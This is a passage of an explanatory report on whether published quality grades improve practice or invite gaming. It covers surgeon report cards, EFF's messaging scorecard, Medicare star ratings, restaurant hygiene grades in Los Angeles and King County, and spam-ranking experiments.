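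Among people who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point. Earlier researchers had found a similar fall and concluded that the report cards had improved care. Dranove and colleagues think the healthier mix of patients explains it. When they followed all heart attack patients, including those who didn't have surgery, those who had been in hospital in the previous year did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 percent, and more of them had another heart attack. Deaths in this group rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in another.

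Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them. Sicker patients waited longer for treatment and had fewer angioplasties, an alternative to bypass in which doctors widen a blocked artery with a small balloon. Hospital spending rose for both groups. When the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

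Because of the report cards, sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a case against all report cards. They studied two states over a few years, too short a time for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve their skills. They suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, not just those who have a particular operation, so that hospitals can't improve their reported results by refusing to operate.

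Public report cards may lead surgeons both to avoid sick patients and to give better care. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post on this research, cites a later study by Chen and Meinecke that also found both effects when report cards were public. If so, a state that made its results private to stop surgeons from avoiding sick patients might also lose the improvement in care.

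### Seven ticks for messaging apps

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published its Secure Messaging Scorecard in November 2014. It rated dozens of messaging apps on seven yes-or-no questions, including whether the provider could read users' messages, whether outsiders could inspect the app's code and whether anyone had independently audited its security. EFF presented the scorecard as a response to Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance.

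The book chapter *What is ‘good’ security?* draws on interviews with EFF staff. One said the table was meant to show developers which features to add, but "it backfired" because users treated it as a list of recommendations. Security researchers complained that some apps had earned all the ticks without being good. Staff also realised that some developers were presenting a high score as a seal of approval.

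Counting ticks on EFF's scorecard for messaging apps made very different apps look alike. Two apps could each have five of the seven ticks even though only one had end-to-end encryption, which prevents the provider from reading messages. EFF's staff worried most about people in countries such as Syria and Egypt, whose physical safety could depend on which app they chose.

EFF also had trouble checking what it was grading. It based some ticks on private emails with developers, and the person in charge of the scorecard estimated that properly auditing 40 apps would have taken a year. In a 2017 study that the chapter describes, participants thought that open code, published designs and security audits made an app less secure, because they believed that security depends on secrecy. A tick could therefore make an app look worse to the people the scorecard was supposed to help.

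EFF archived its *Secure Messaging Scorecard* in 2016 and told people not to use it. In a notice on the scorecard, EFF wrote that many of the apps had since changed, some for the better and some for the worse. The staff considered replacing it with a guide that sorted apps into tiers, with the top tier left empty because no app was good enough, but they gave up on that too. EFF later explained that the scorecard format had "dangerously oversimplified" the question.

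Scoring the apps was difficult partly because people need protection from different threats. Strong encryption helps someone who fears government surveillance, but EFF pointed out that disappearing messages may matter more to someone whose spouse can pick up their phone. A single total score can't rank apps correctly for both people, even if every developer is honest.

The scorecard is weaker evidence of gaming than the surgery study. The interviews don't show how many developers exaggerated their results, whether the apps became safer, or whether any user was harmed. They also don't rule out that the scorecard persuaded some developers to add encryption, as EFF had hoped.

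## The case that the design of the grade decides

EFF's scorecard had problems partly because it added up ticks, which gave equal credit to features that protect people to very different degrees. A better formula might have ranked the apps more sensibly. People who hold the third view of public grades think that, in general, the same companies will repair faults under one grade and merely raise their scores under another, depending on what the grader measures, how it weights the results and where it puts the cut-offs.

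The star ratings of American Medicare Advantage plans are a good test of this idea, because each year from 2009 the government changed how it converted measured quality into stars. In this programme, older and disabled Americans choose among subsidised plans from private insurers, and the government gives each plan one to five stars. In *What’s behind that five-star rating?*, a summary for the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, the economist Benjamin Vatter reports that insurers responded quickly to the changes. They invested more when a change put them at risk of losing stars, and they favoured the kinds of quality that carried the most weight. Sometimes they overspent on things that counted heavily toward the stars but that customers valued little.

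Vatter (2025), in *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, estimates that a better formula would produce benefits worth 3.7 monthly premiums. More than half of this would come from better plans, and the rest from better-informed choices. A pass-or-fail grade with the right pass mark would achieve 98 percent of the benefit. In an earlier version of the work, the best pass mark would have failed 62.6 percent of plans at their existing quality, but Vatter expected insurers to improve enough to cut that to 26.5 percent. These forecasts come from an economic model rather than a trial. But insurers did respond to past changes, and their responses are hard to explain if all grades have the same effect.

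### Why a letter can motivate more than a number

Suppose an A brings a New York restaurant $1,000 a month more than a B, and removing each violation point costs the owner $150 a month. An owner with 15 points can get down to 13, which earns an A, for $300. An owner with 19 points has to spend $900, which is still worthwhile. An owner with 20 points would have to spend $1,050, so he gives up. An owner with 13 points already has an A and does nothing.

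Suppose the city posts exact scores instead, and diners' reactions make each point worth $100 a month to an owner. No owner will spend $150 to remove a point, so the letter grade does more good. If each point were worth $200, every owner would keep cleaning, including those with 13 and 20 points, and the exact score would do more good.

Grant and Green (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Thresholds*, worked out this reasoning for students' grades. They also allowed for measurement error, which gives people just inside a cut-off a reason to try a little harder in case their next result is unlucky. In their simulations, cut-offs seemed to produce better overall effort only when people would hardly have tried with exact scores. Los Angeles restaurants may have been close to that position before 1998.

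Grant and Green tested five predictions of the theory on students' results at two universities, and the data contradicted all of them. Either the grade boundaries didn't make students work noticeably harder, or the extra work didn't help. By contrast, *The effect of nonlinear incentives on performance*, a study of introductory economics students, found that final marks clustered slightly above the boundaries and that how close students were to a boundary before the final exam affected how well they did in it. The theory is therefore plausible but unsettled, even for the students it was meant to describe.

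Coarse grades may also work through status. In *Grading Exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2009) modelled students who care mainly about their rank in the class. A strong student who can beat a weak one without studying has no reason to work under exact scores, since they put the strong student on top either way. If an A requires 90 and the strong student can reach 90 only by studying, not studying means sharing a B with the weak student. Dubey and Geanakoplos conclude that when abilities differ widely, the best fixed scale is always coarse and awards fewer As than there are top students. A company that wants to look better than its competitors might respond the same way, but only if the A is scarce.

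In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) give a different reason to withhold exact scores: more companies will agree to be graded. Suppose companies' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect, and getting a grade costs a company $40. If the grader publishes exact scores, only companies at 80 or above apply. A company at 80 keeps $40 after paying for the grade. It would get the same $40 without one, because ungraded companies range from 0 to 80 and average 40.

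If the grader instead publishes only whether a company scored above 50, buyers expect a company that passes to be worth $75. It keeps $35 after the cost, compared with $25 if it stays ungraded, so every company above 50 applies. Buyers know less about the best companies but more about the middling ones, and their typical error in judging a company's quality (the root mean square) falls from about 21 points to 14. It falls further, to about 10, if the grader gives a plain pass from 40 to 80 and exact scores above that.

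This argument holds each company's quality fixed, so it doesn't show that coarse grades make anyone improve. It also applies only when the grader needs the company's permission. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels that Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen think coarser mandatory grades would hurt consumers. A health department can inspect kitchens without permission, so it needs another reason to post letter grades, such as making them quick for passers-by to read.

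### When more people rely on a score

A grader also has to consider how much will depend on the result. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in how they would behave if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can inflate a score. The table applies the idea to four imaginary companies. Gaming adds nothing to their scores when nobody uses the scores, but companies that are good at gaming put more effort into it as more customers pay attention.

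| Company | Score when nobody uses it | Score when a few customers use it | Score when most customers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good security, bad at gaming | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Good security, good at gaming | 70 | 75 | 95 |
| Poor security, bad at gaming | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Poor security, good at gaming | 50 | 55 | 75 |

Customers can still use the score to tell good security from poor when few of them rely on it, but when most do, a company with poor security scores 75 and beats a well-protected company with 70. This happens because some companies are better able to game the score than others. If all four companies inflated their scores by 25 points, customers could subtract 25.

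Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend that decision-makers rely on a score less than the data seem to justify. Suppose an insurer credits companies with 0.7 points of real security for each extra point of score, and its data show that 0.7 is correct. If the insurer commits to crediting only 0.6, companies have less reason to game the score, and each extra point might come to reflect 0.75 points of real security. The insurer then gives each point less credit than the data justify, but it judges companies more accurately overall.

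That commitment is hard to keep. The insurer's own data will give it a reason to raise the credit to 0.75, which would bring the gaming back. In a competitive market, an insurer that underuses a score also loses out to rivals that don't. A public grader has even less control, because it can't dictate how much thousands of readers trust its letters.

The model treats everything companies do to raise their scores as gaming. If some of it is real repair work, relying less on the score also reduces repairs. Higher stakes also don't always make a score less informative. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test, which was used either to assess their schools or to decide admission to the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when university places were at stake, which fits with rich students preparing more.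 But the high-stakes scores, though less fair, were also more informative about how students would do at university.

Making a score harder to game can also backfire. Gans and Kominers show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that this depends on what people use the score for. If the score sets a price, such as an insurance premium, and most of the differences in scores came from gaming, a partial improvement can make buyers trust the score so much more that gaming becomes more profitable. The problem doesn't arise if people use the score to hand out a fixed number of places by rank.

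### When most restaurants have an A

Signal dilution can set in even when every grade is honest. The Transparency Policy Project reports that 58 percent of Los Angeles County restaurants got an A when the grade cards began in 1998, and 83 percent did by 2003. Information theory gives a way to measure what this did to the card. If *p* is the share of restaurants with an A, and all the other results count as "not A", the average information in a card is

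−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The average was about 0.98 bits in 1998 (0.58 × 0.79 + 0.42 × 1.25) and about 0.66 bits in 2003 (0.83 × 0.27 + 0.17 × 2.56). Between those years, the information in an A fell from 0.79 bits to 0.27, and the information in a result below A rose from 1.25 to 2.56. From 2022 to 2024, when county inspectors gave 96 percent As, the average was only 0.24 bits.

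The formula uses only the share of As, so it can't show why the share rose. Suppose 58 of 100 restaurants are clean, and exactly those 58 have an A. If 25 of the dirty ones then clean up and get As, 83 restaurants are clean and 83 have an A. If the inspectors instead become lenient and give As to 25 dirty restaurants, 83 have an A but only 58 are clean. The average is 0.66 bits in both cases.

The mix of letters in the windows is the same in both cases, but diners learn much less from the card when inspectors are lenient. After the clean-up, every kitchen with an A is still clean, and the card provides 0.66 bits of information about cleanliness. That is less than before, mainly because there are fewer dirty kitchens to warn people about. With lenient inspectors, 25 of the 83 kitchens with an A (30 percent) are dirty, and the card provides only about 0.25 bits.

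A large cluster of restaurants at or just above the cut-off is equally ambiguous. In October 1998, the county's director of public health, Jonathan Fielding, said the new grades had made food safer. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County* pointed out that his only evidence was that restaurants were getting higher grades, and he acknowledged that he was assuming safety had improved. To test that assumption, researchers need a measure that restaurants and inspectors can't easily influence, such as hospital admissions.

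### Making an A harder to get

The usual remedy for too many As is to tighten the grading. In LAist's *Why That 'A' Grade At Your Favorite Restaurant May Not Mean Much*, Los Angeles officials admitted that restaurants with significant violations were still getting As. Besides the 3-point deduction for major violations, the county later began taking off 7 more points for each problem serious enough to close a restaurant, such as a sewage leak or vermin, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016). If restaurants behave like the Medicare insurers, the threat of losing an A should push some of them to improve. But the 96 percent share of As from 2022 to 2024 came after these changes, so the tightening didn't make As scarce.

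Tightening the grading rules also makes grades from different years hard to compare. Anyone comparing the share of A grades before and after 2016 could mistake the effect of the new deductions for worse hygiene. The county could avoid this by scoring the same inspection reports under both sets of rules for a year and publishing both totals. To do this, a grader needs to have kept the inspection reports as well as the letters.

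Leaving the criteria unchanged causes a similar problem in computer security. The temperature at which food spoils stays the same, but researchers keep finding new weaknesses in encryption, which is partly why SSL Labs has tightened its grades several times. If it hadn't, a new A would require the same settings as an old one but offer less protection against the attacks known when it was awarded.

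### Four questions that separate the three views

People who think a grade's design decides its effect can explain almost any result after the fact by crediting success to good design and blaming failure on bad design. To make their view testable, they have to say beforehand which feature of a grade will matter and what will happen if the grader changes it. The table lists four questions on which the three views differ and, for each question, a finding that would support each view.

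| Question | Published grades improve practice | Published grades invite gaming | Design decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the grade track the outcome? | Parties with better grades suffer less harm, even after people start acting on the grades | The link between grades and harm weakens once people act on the grades | The link is strong for some indicators and weak for others |
| Does publication cause change beyond private notice, default settings or law? | Published parties become safer than similar parties that got only a private report | Published parties raise their scores more, but suffer just as much harm | Publication has an effect only where readers see the grade and can act on it |
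| Does the effort go into practice or only into the score? | Work that the grader doesn't check holds steady or improves | Work that the grader doesn't check gets worse | Effort moves when the grader changes the weights or cut-offs |
| Does the signal last? | As become common and harm keeps falling | As become common and harm doesn't fall | Tightening makes the grades differ again, and better grades still go with less harm |

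A grade can correlate with breaches without reducing them, because careful companies may both get good grades and suffer fewer breaches. That correlation is enough for a customer choosing a supplier, but not for a government that wants all suppliers to become safer.

Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether publishing grades matters, since a new default setting or law can also raise scores. If organizations with published grades change by the same amount as those with unpublished grades, that is evidence against both the supporters' claim that publication improves practice and the critics' claim that it causes gaming.

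What graded organizations do between inspections shows most clearly where their effort goes. An official in Orange County, which inspected restaurants without grading them, told the Los Angeles Times in *Inspections but No Grades for O.C. Eateries* that owners with grades cared more about scores than about the violations behind them. The official warned that after a good result, "they may go back to previous practices" with the sticker still in the window. This was the opinion of someone defending a rival system.

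Researchers need years to establish whether the signal lasts, and they have to measure the harm the same way throughout. If hospitals began testing more patients for food poisoning, recorded cases could rise even as kitchens became cleaner.

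## Restaurant hygiene grades: scores, illness and inspectors

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) estimated that Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reexamined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the end of a salmonella outbreak better explained most of the fall.

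By then the estimate was widely cited. In an online appendix, Ho and colleagues list 44 places in seven countries that had debated since 2003 whether to publish restaurants' hygiene results. In 27 of those debates, somebody cited the fall in illness in Los Angeles.

### Scores and takings in Los Angeles

Jin and Leslie had records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, of the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants from their sales tax payments, and of hospital admissions throughout California from 1995 to 1999. The cards took effect only a month after the county voted for them, so restaurants had little time to prepare.

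The average inspection score rose from about 75 points in 1996 to about 90 by the end of 1998, but much of that rise was unrelated to the cards. Until July 1997, inspectors could deduct up to 40 points for their overall impression of a restaurant. Dropping that item raised scores by about 8 points. After allowing for this and a smaller rule change in March 1998, Jin and Leslie attributed a 4.4-point rise to compulsory cards. Every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, so they had no ungraded restaurants for comparison and based this estimate mainly on scores before and after the cards.

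The evidence on revenue is stronger. Inspectors arrived at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score changed. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A and by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B.

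A single point at the cut-off could therefore make a large difference to a restaurant's revenue, and inspectors knew this. Scores formed a smooth curve before the grade cards were introduced, but afterwards there was a tall spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie thought lenient inspectors were a far more plausible cause than owners who cleaned just enough to get an A.

Jin and Leslie therefore looked at faults that an inspector would find hard to ignore. Poor ventilation or a damaged wall will still be there at the next visit, when a different inspector may ask why nobody recorded it. Deductions for such faults fell by 19 percent, which suggests that some owners made real repairs, although this evidence still relies on the inspectors' own records.

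### How Jin and Leslie arrived at 20 percent

In 1998, the first year of the cards, Los Angeles hospitals admitted 13.3 percent fewer people with food-related digestive illness than in 1997. In the rest of California, such admissions rose by 3.2 percent. To check whether Los Angeles hospitals had become less willing to admit people with stomach complaints, Jin and Leslie also counted admissions for digestive disorders that have little to do with food poisoning, such as ulcers. Those rose by 2.9 percent in Los Angeles.

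Economists call the full version of this comparison a triple difference:

effect = (ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF elsewhere) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD elsewhere).

*F* is the logarithm of admissions for foodborne illness, *D* is the logarithm of admissions for other digestive disorders, and Δ is the change from before 1998 to after. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the influence of anything that affected the whole state, such as a hot summer. Subtracting the change in other digestive disorders removes the influence of anything that affected admissions for all digestive disorders in Los Angeles. Because the admissions are in logarithms, an effect of −0.22 means a fall of about 20 percent.

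If something else changed at about the time the cards arrived, and it affected only foodborne illness and only the Los Angeles area, the calculation includes its effect in the estimate for the cards.

### The eggs

Ho and colleagues had accepted the result and were using it to plan a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. But hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much from year to year that a trial based on them would probably have missed even a 20 percent fall. To find out why Los Angeles had produced such a clear result, they obtained California's hospital records for 1983 to 2009. They also collected reports of the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state, which are far more numerous than admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, but 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

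The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit southern California in the years before the cards. Investigators traced much of it to contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and illness fell. Northern California saw no similar fall because it had largely escaped the outbreak.

Jin and Leslie's records began in 1995, just after illness peaked in Los Angeles. The records showed illness falling faster there than in the rest of the state, but did not cover the earlier surge. Neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, had a similar rise and fall.

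| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, when Los Angeles restaurants began displaying grades, cases fell by about 20 percent there and by about 41 percent in Orange County.

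Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. They repeated Jin and Leslie's calculation as if the other nine counties of southern California had introduced grade cards in 1998. None of them had changed its policy in those years. San Diego and Riverside had been grading restaurants for decades, and the rest did not grade at all. The calculation still showed a fall of about 24 percent for compulsory cards in these counties, compared with about 27 percent for Los Angeles in Ho and colleagues' version of the data. The difference was well within what chance could produce.

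### The missing term

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in how Jin and Leslie specified their triple-difference model. It allowed foodborne illness and other digestive disorders to follow separate trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one everywhere else. Across the state, however, admissions for foodborne illness fell while those for other digestive disorders rose.

The consequences are easiest to see with the rest of southern California as the comparison. Foodborne admissions there changed by −0.19 on the logarithmic scale and other digestive admissions by +0.09. The changes in Los Angeles were almost identical, at −0.19 and +0.08. The correct calculation is

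(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

or practically no effect. Jin and Leslie's model replaces both of southern California's trends with their average, −0.05. With the slightly different figures that this model gives for Los Angeles, the calculation becomes

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29,

which is a fall of about 25 percent. All of it comes from averaging two trends that should have stayed apart.

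The fault mattered less in Jin and Leslie's own comparison, which was with the whole of the rest of California. Adding the missing term there reduces the estimated fall under compulsory cards from about 27 percent to about 18 percent. Jin and Leslie had also left out campylobacter, a bacterium that rivals salmonella as a cause of food poisoning. Including it shrinks the estimated fall further, to about 10 percent, which could easily be chance.

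The cards may still have affected illness. The corrected estimate compared with southern California is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are too few, and too dependent on single outbreaks, to reveal a modest benefit. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customer demand, so they offer no evidence against them.

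Even a well-established fall in illness would have been hard to attribute to the cards alone because, as Ho and colleagues point out, the ordinance that created them also required restaurant managers to obtain a food-handling certificate. The head of the county health department called the whole package a "Marshall Plan for restaurant inspections".

### The reply

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal. They maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested this might be because the cards had also made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner. A chain with branches in both Los Angeles and Orange County, for example, might have raised its standards everywhere.

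Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that such a spillover would have had to spread implausibly fast and far. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each only once or twice a year, so most had no card in the first months of 1998. Yet the supposed effect appeared at full strength across the region in the first quarter, whereas a spillover should have started in Los Angeles and reached other counties later. The decline had also begun in 1994, more than three years before anyone saw a card.

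Handan-Nader and Ho then added just two years, 1993 and 1994, to the data in the reply. The longer data captured the outbreak and clearly showed that Los Angeles and northern California had followed different trends before the cards, so northern California can't show what would have happened in Los Angeles without them. The rest of southern California had followed the same trend as Los Angeles. Comparing Los Angeles with northern California alone still gives an estimated fall of about 22 percent, even with the missing term included, but the outbreak had spared northern California.

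The two sides ended up disagreeing less than the titles of their papers suggest. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie accepted that the results that included the missing term were more trustworthy. Both sides also agree that media attention and political pressure in Los Angeles make it difficult to isolate the effect of the cards.

The outbreak is the more convincing explanation for the fall in admissions. It had a known source, it began and ended at the right times, and it accounts for Orange County without extra assumptions. The Los Angeles evidence now shows only that customers responded to the letters and that scores rose, partly because inspectors were lenient. The 20 percent estimate should no longer count as evidence that grades prevent illness.

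In 2005, a team that included Jin, Leslie and county health officials reported a smaller fall of 13.1 percent, using data from 1993 to 2000. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that encourages cities to adopt grading, still cites that figure in support. When Ho and colleagues tried to reproduce the simplest version of the analysis, they got a fall of about 4 percent, which was indistinguishable from zero. They could get about 14 percent only by leaving out the places and periods with the fewest admissions.

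They suspect that the 2005 team did something similar by accident. Zero has no logarithm, so a month without admissions drops out of the analysis unless the researcher adjusts for it. Complete records would have contained 10,944 observations, but the published analysis had 7,972.

### The trial in King County

The trial that Ho and colleagues had been planning went ahead in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. In *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020) describe it as the first randomised test of whether restaurant grades affect health. Elias worked for the county's food protection programme, the body being evaluated.

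The researchers could not assign individual restaurants at random, because officials can rarely trace an illness to the restaurant that caused it. Of 3,280 customer complaints between 2011 and 2016, laboratories confirmed a link to a King County restaurant in only 21. The county also insisted on grading every area in 2017, but it couldn't train all its inspectors at once. So the researchers divided much of the county into four regions with similar histories of foodborne illness, and randomly chose which region would start grading in each quarter of the year. They then compared regions that had started with those still waiting.

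King County had also tried to avoid the known weaknesses of letter grades. Its four ratings run from "Needs to improve" to "Excellent". They usually reflect a restaurant's last four inspections rather than a single one, and count only the more dangerous violations. The county also adjusts the ratings for differences in strictness between inspection areas. Before the launch, it sent inspectors out in pairs to score the same kitchens independently. An earlier randomised trial had found that this made their scoring more accurate and consistent.

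Reported cases of foodborne illness rose by about 14 percent relative to the waiting regions, and hospital admissions barely changed, but both results were compatible with chance. The researchers had planned the trial around reported illnesses and estimated an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall. At best, the data are compatible with a fall of about 7 percent in reported illnesses, which would have saved about $220,000 a year from the two most common infections. Preparing the scheme had taken between 5 and 20 percent of the effort of an $11 million food safety programme for two years.

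The second part of the trial examined kitchen practices more directly. For 18 months, inspectors from outside the county, trained with help from the US Food and Drug Administration, visited randomly chosen restaurants and watched how staff handled food. They gave no grades and sent no reports to the owners, so neither they nor the restaurants had much to gain from a good result. They recorded 3 percent more violations in regions with grading than in regions without it, and 5 percent fewer in restaurants that had already had a graded inspection. Neither difference was statistically significant.

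The county's own inspectors recorded far fewer red violations after grading began. They recorded about the same number of less serious violations, which don't affect the rating. If cooks had become more careful, the outside inspectors should have noticed. Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the county's inspectors had probably become less willing to record violations that would lower a restaurant's rating.

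This is the clearest evidence in the restaurant studies that a score can improve without any improvement in practice. It also counts against the view that good design is enough, because King County had addressed several of the standard complaints about letter grades. A supporter of that view could reply that the county had weakened the incentive, because an owner who cleans up today may wait a long time for a better card when the rating depends on four inspections.

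The trial could also have missed an effect that takes a year or two to build up, because the illness data ended in early 2018, when the last region had been grading for only a few months. Some diners and restaurant chains cross regional boundaries, which would make the regions look more alike. The outside inspectors' results don't rule out a modest improvement of roughly one fewer violation per visit.

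One hint of a benefit in the trial was that the county confirmed more outbreaks from customers' complaints after grading began. The cards may have prompted more useful reports, because they carried a code linking to instructions on the health department's website for reporting an illness. But most of the increase came from the first region to start grading, which also had a shellfish outbreak at about that time.

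### What inspectors do near a cut-off

King County's managers had worried about lenient inspectors from the start because the problem had already occurred elsewhere. San Diego County, which also gives an A at 90 points, had the same kind of spike in its scores in 2011 as Los Angeles had after 1998. A San Diego inspector had explained it decades earlier, in an interview that Handan-Nader and colleagues quote. "Some inspectors will give out a B for an 89," the inspector said, but this one preferred to give the owner a warning.

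An inspector who does this may not think of it as cheating. Many violations are matters of judgment, and an inspector who gives a B faces an argument with an owner who is about to lose money. Handan-Nader and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kovacs and colleagues, who found that inspectors were more likely to nudge a score over a cut-off when they had social ties to the restaurant. Rotating inspectors might help, though a new inspector would know less about a kitchen's past problems.

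Grades can also be unreliable because inspectors differ in how strict they are, even if none of them favours any restaurant. In a 2012 study of New York, Ho concluded that inspectors differed so much that the city's letters were a poor guide to hygiene, and that grading had distorted how the city used its inspectors. If a strict inspector gives a clean kitchen a B, inspectors return sooner, using time that a dirtier kitchen may have needed.

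Other research on New York is more favourable. Wong and colleagues (2015) evaluated the city's grades using the violations that inspectors recorded, and CityHealth credits the programme with improving sanitary conditions. Handan-Nader and colleagues object that such a study can't separate cleaner kitchens from more forgiving inspectors. They compare it to judging from teachers' marks alone whether a minimum grade for military enlistment made students learn more. New York's kitchens may still have improved, but the evidence from King County makes it hard to accept inspection records as sufficient proof.

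Firestone and Hedberg (2018) avoided the problem by studying illness, which is better evidence than inspectors' own records. They found that salmonella infections fell faster in New York City than in the rest of the state after grading began. But like the Los Angeles study, theirs compares one graded place with its surroundings, and anything else that reduced salmonella in the city during those years would produce the same pattern. The King County trial is less exposed to this risk because it randomized which region started first.

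### Compulsory and voluntary display

A hygiene grading scheme can require restaurants to display their ratings or let owners decide. In the United Kingdom, Wales made display mandatory in 2013 and Northern Ireland in 2016, while England left the choice to owners. A display law will put more ratings in windows, but that increase isn't evidence that kitchens are cleaner.

Each city in Los Angeles County could decide whether to make display compulsory, which allows a direct comparison. By the end of 1998, about 80 percent of restaurants were in cities that had done so. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 where it was voluntary. The gap is small, but owners in the voluntary cities may have started cleaning because they expected a compulsory rule to follow. Ho and colleagues found that the cities that never adopted the rule were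 also smaller, richer and less ethnically diverse.

Voluntary display did change what customers could learn. Revenue at restaurants with an A rose 3.3 percent in the voluntary cities, compared with 5.7 percent in the compulsory ones, and restaurants with a B or a C did not do clearly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie think news reports had led people to believe that every restaurant had to show its card. A diner who saw no card would then have assumed the inspector hadn't come yet, so an owner with a B could hide it without losing much business.

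Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, introduced voluntary grades in 2011. Inspectors still visited every restaurant, but owners could choose whether to be graded. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. According to the American Economic Association, many of the best restaurants chose not to disclose a grade, whereas the theory of unravelling predicts that only the worst would do so.

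Economists call this countersignalling. A restaurant with an excellent reputation may gain little from proving that it is clean, and an A in its window would group it with the many ordinary restaurants that also have one. Some of the cleanest kitchens in Phoenix's county had no grade, so a missing grade was not always a bad sign.

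## Field experiments that published security rankings

Spam can be traced to its source because every email comes from an IP address, and public records show whose network that address belongs to. Andrew Whinston, John Quarterman and their colleagues used this to test whether publishing a security ranking changes behaviour. Members of the group had proposed a public rating agency for security, so they had a stake in the result.

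### From a spam message to a ranked organisation

According to He and colleagues, over 90 percent of spam comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. These computers may also steal passwords or help attack other sites, so outgoing spam can be a sign of more serious problems.

The researchers took their counts from two blocklists, the Composite Blocking List (CBL) and the much smaller Passive Spam Block List (PSBL). Blocklist operators set spam traps, which are email accounts that no genuine sender has a reason to write to, and record where the spam comes from. The researchers then matched each sending address to a network and each network to its owner.

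The American experiment ranked organisations within each industry on four lists. For each of the two blocklists, one list ranked them by number of spam messages and another by number of sending addresses. First place was the worst, and an organisation in place *k* on a list of *n* received *n* − *k* points, so more points meant more spam. In an industry of 100, a bank that came 3rd, 5th, 10th and 20th would have 97 + 95 + 90 + 80 = 362 points. All organisations without spam shared the best rank.

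### A private report or a public one

The experiment began in January 2014 with 7,919 American organisations. The researchers sorted them into 39 industries and five size bands, then formed sets of three with similar amounts of earlier spam. They randomly assigned one member of each set to a control group, one to receive a private report and one to receive a public report.

At the end of January and March, organisations in both report groups received emails listing their spam volume, their rank among their peers and the addresses sending the spam. Those in the public group were told that anyone could look up their results on a website, while those in the private group were told that nobody else could find theirs. Unlike the Wisconsin hospital study, this experiment assigned all three groups at random, so it gives a cleaner comparison of the effects of awareness and publicity.

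Across all the organisations, neither report had a statistically significant effect over the next six months. When the researchers divided the organisations by how much spam they had sent before, only the top quarter responded clearly to the public report. These "large spammers" had sent at least 48 messages a month by the blocklist's count, a low threshold.

*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, also reports a significant reduction in spam among large spammers when the information was public. The table below converts estimates from the 2015 conference version into approximate percentages, with 95 percent confidence intervals (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

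| Report to large spammers | Spam compared with the control group, February to July 2014 | Spam compared with the control group, February and April 2014 only |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 7% less (26% less to 17% more) | 15% less (34% less to 9% more) |
| Public | 24% less (41% less to 4% less) | 27% less (43% less to 5% less) |

The text of the 2015 version gives a far larger effect, in which the public group sent "only about 30%" of the control group's spam. The coefficient in its table implies that the public group sent about 76 percent of the control group's spam.

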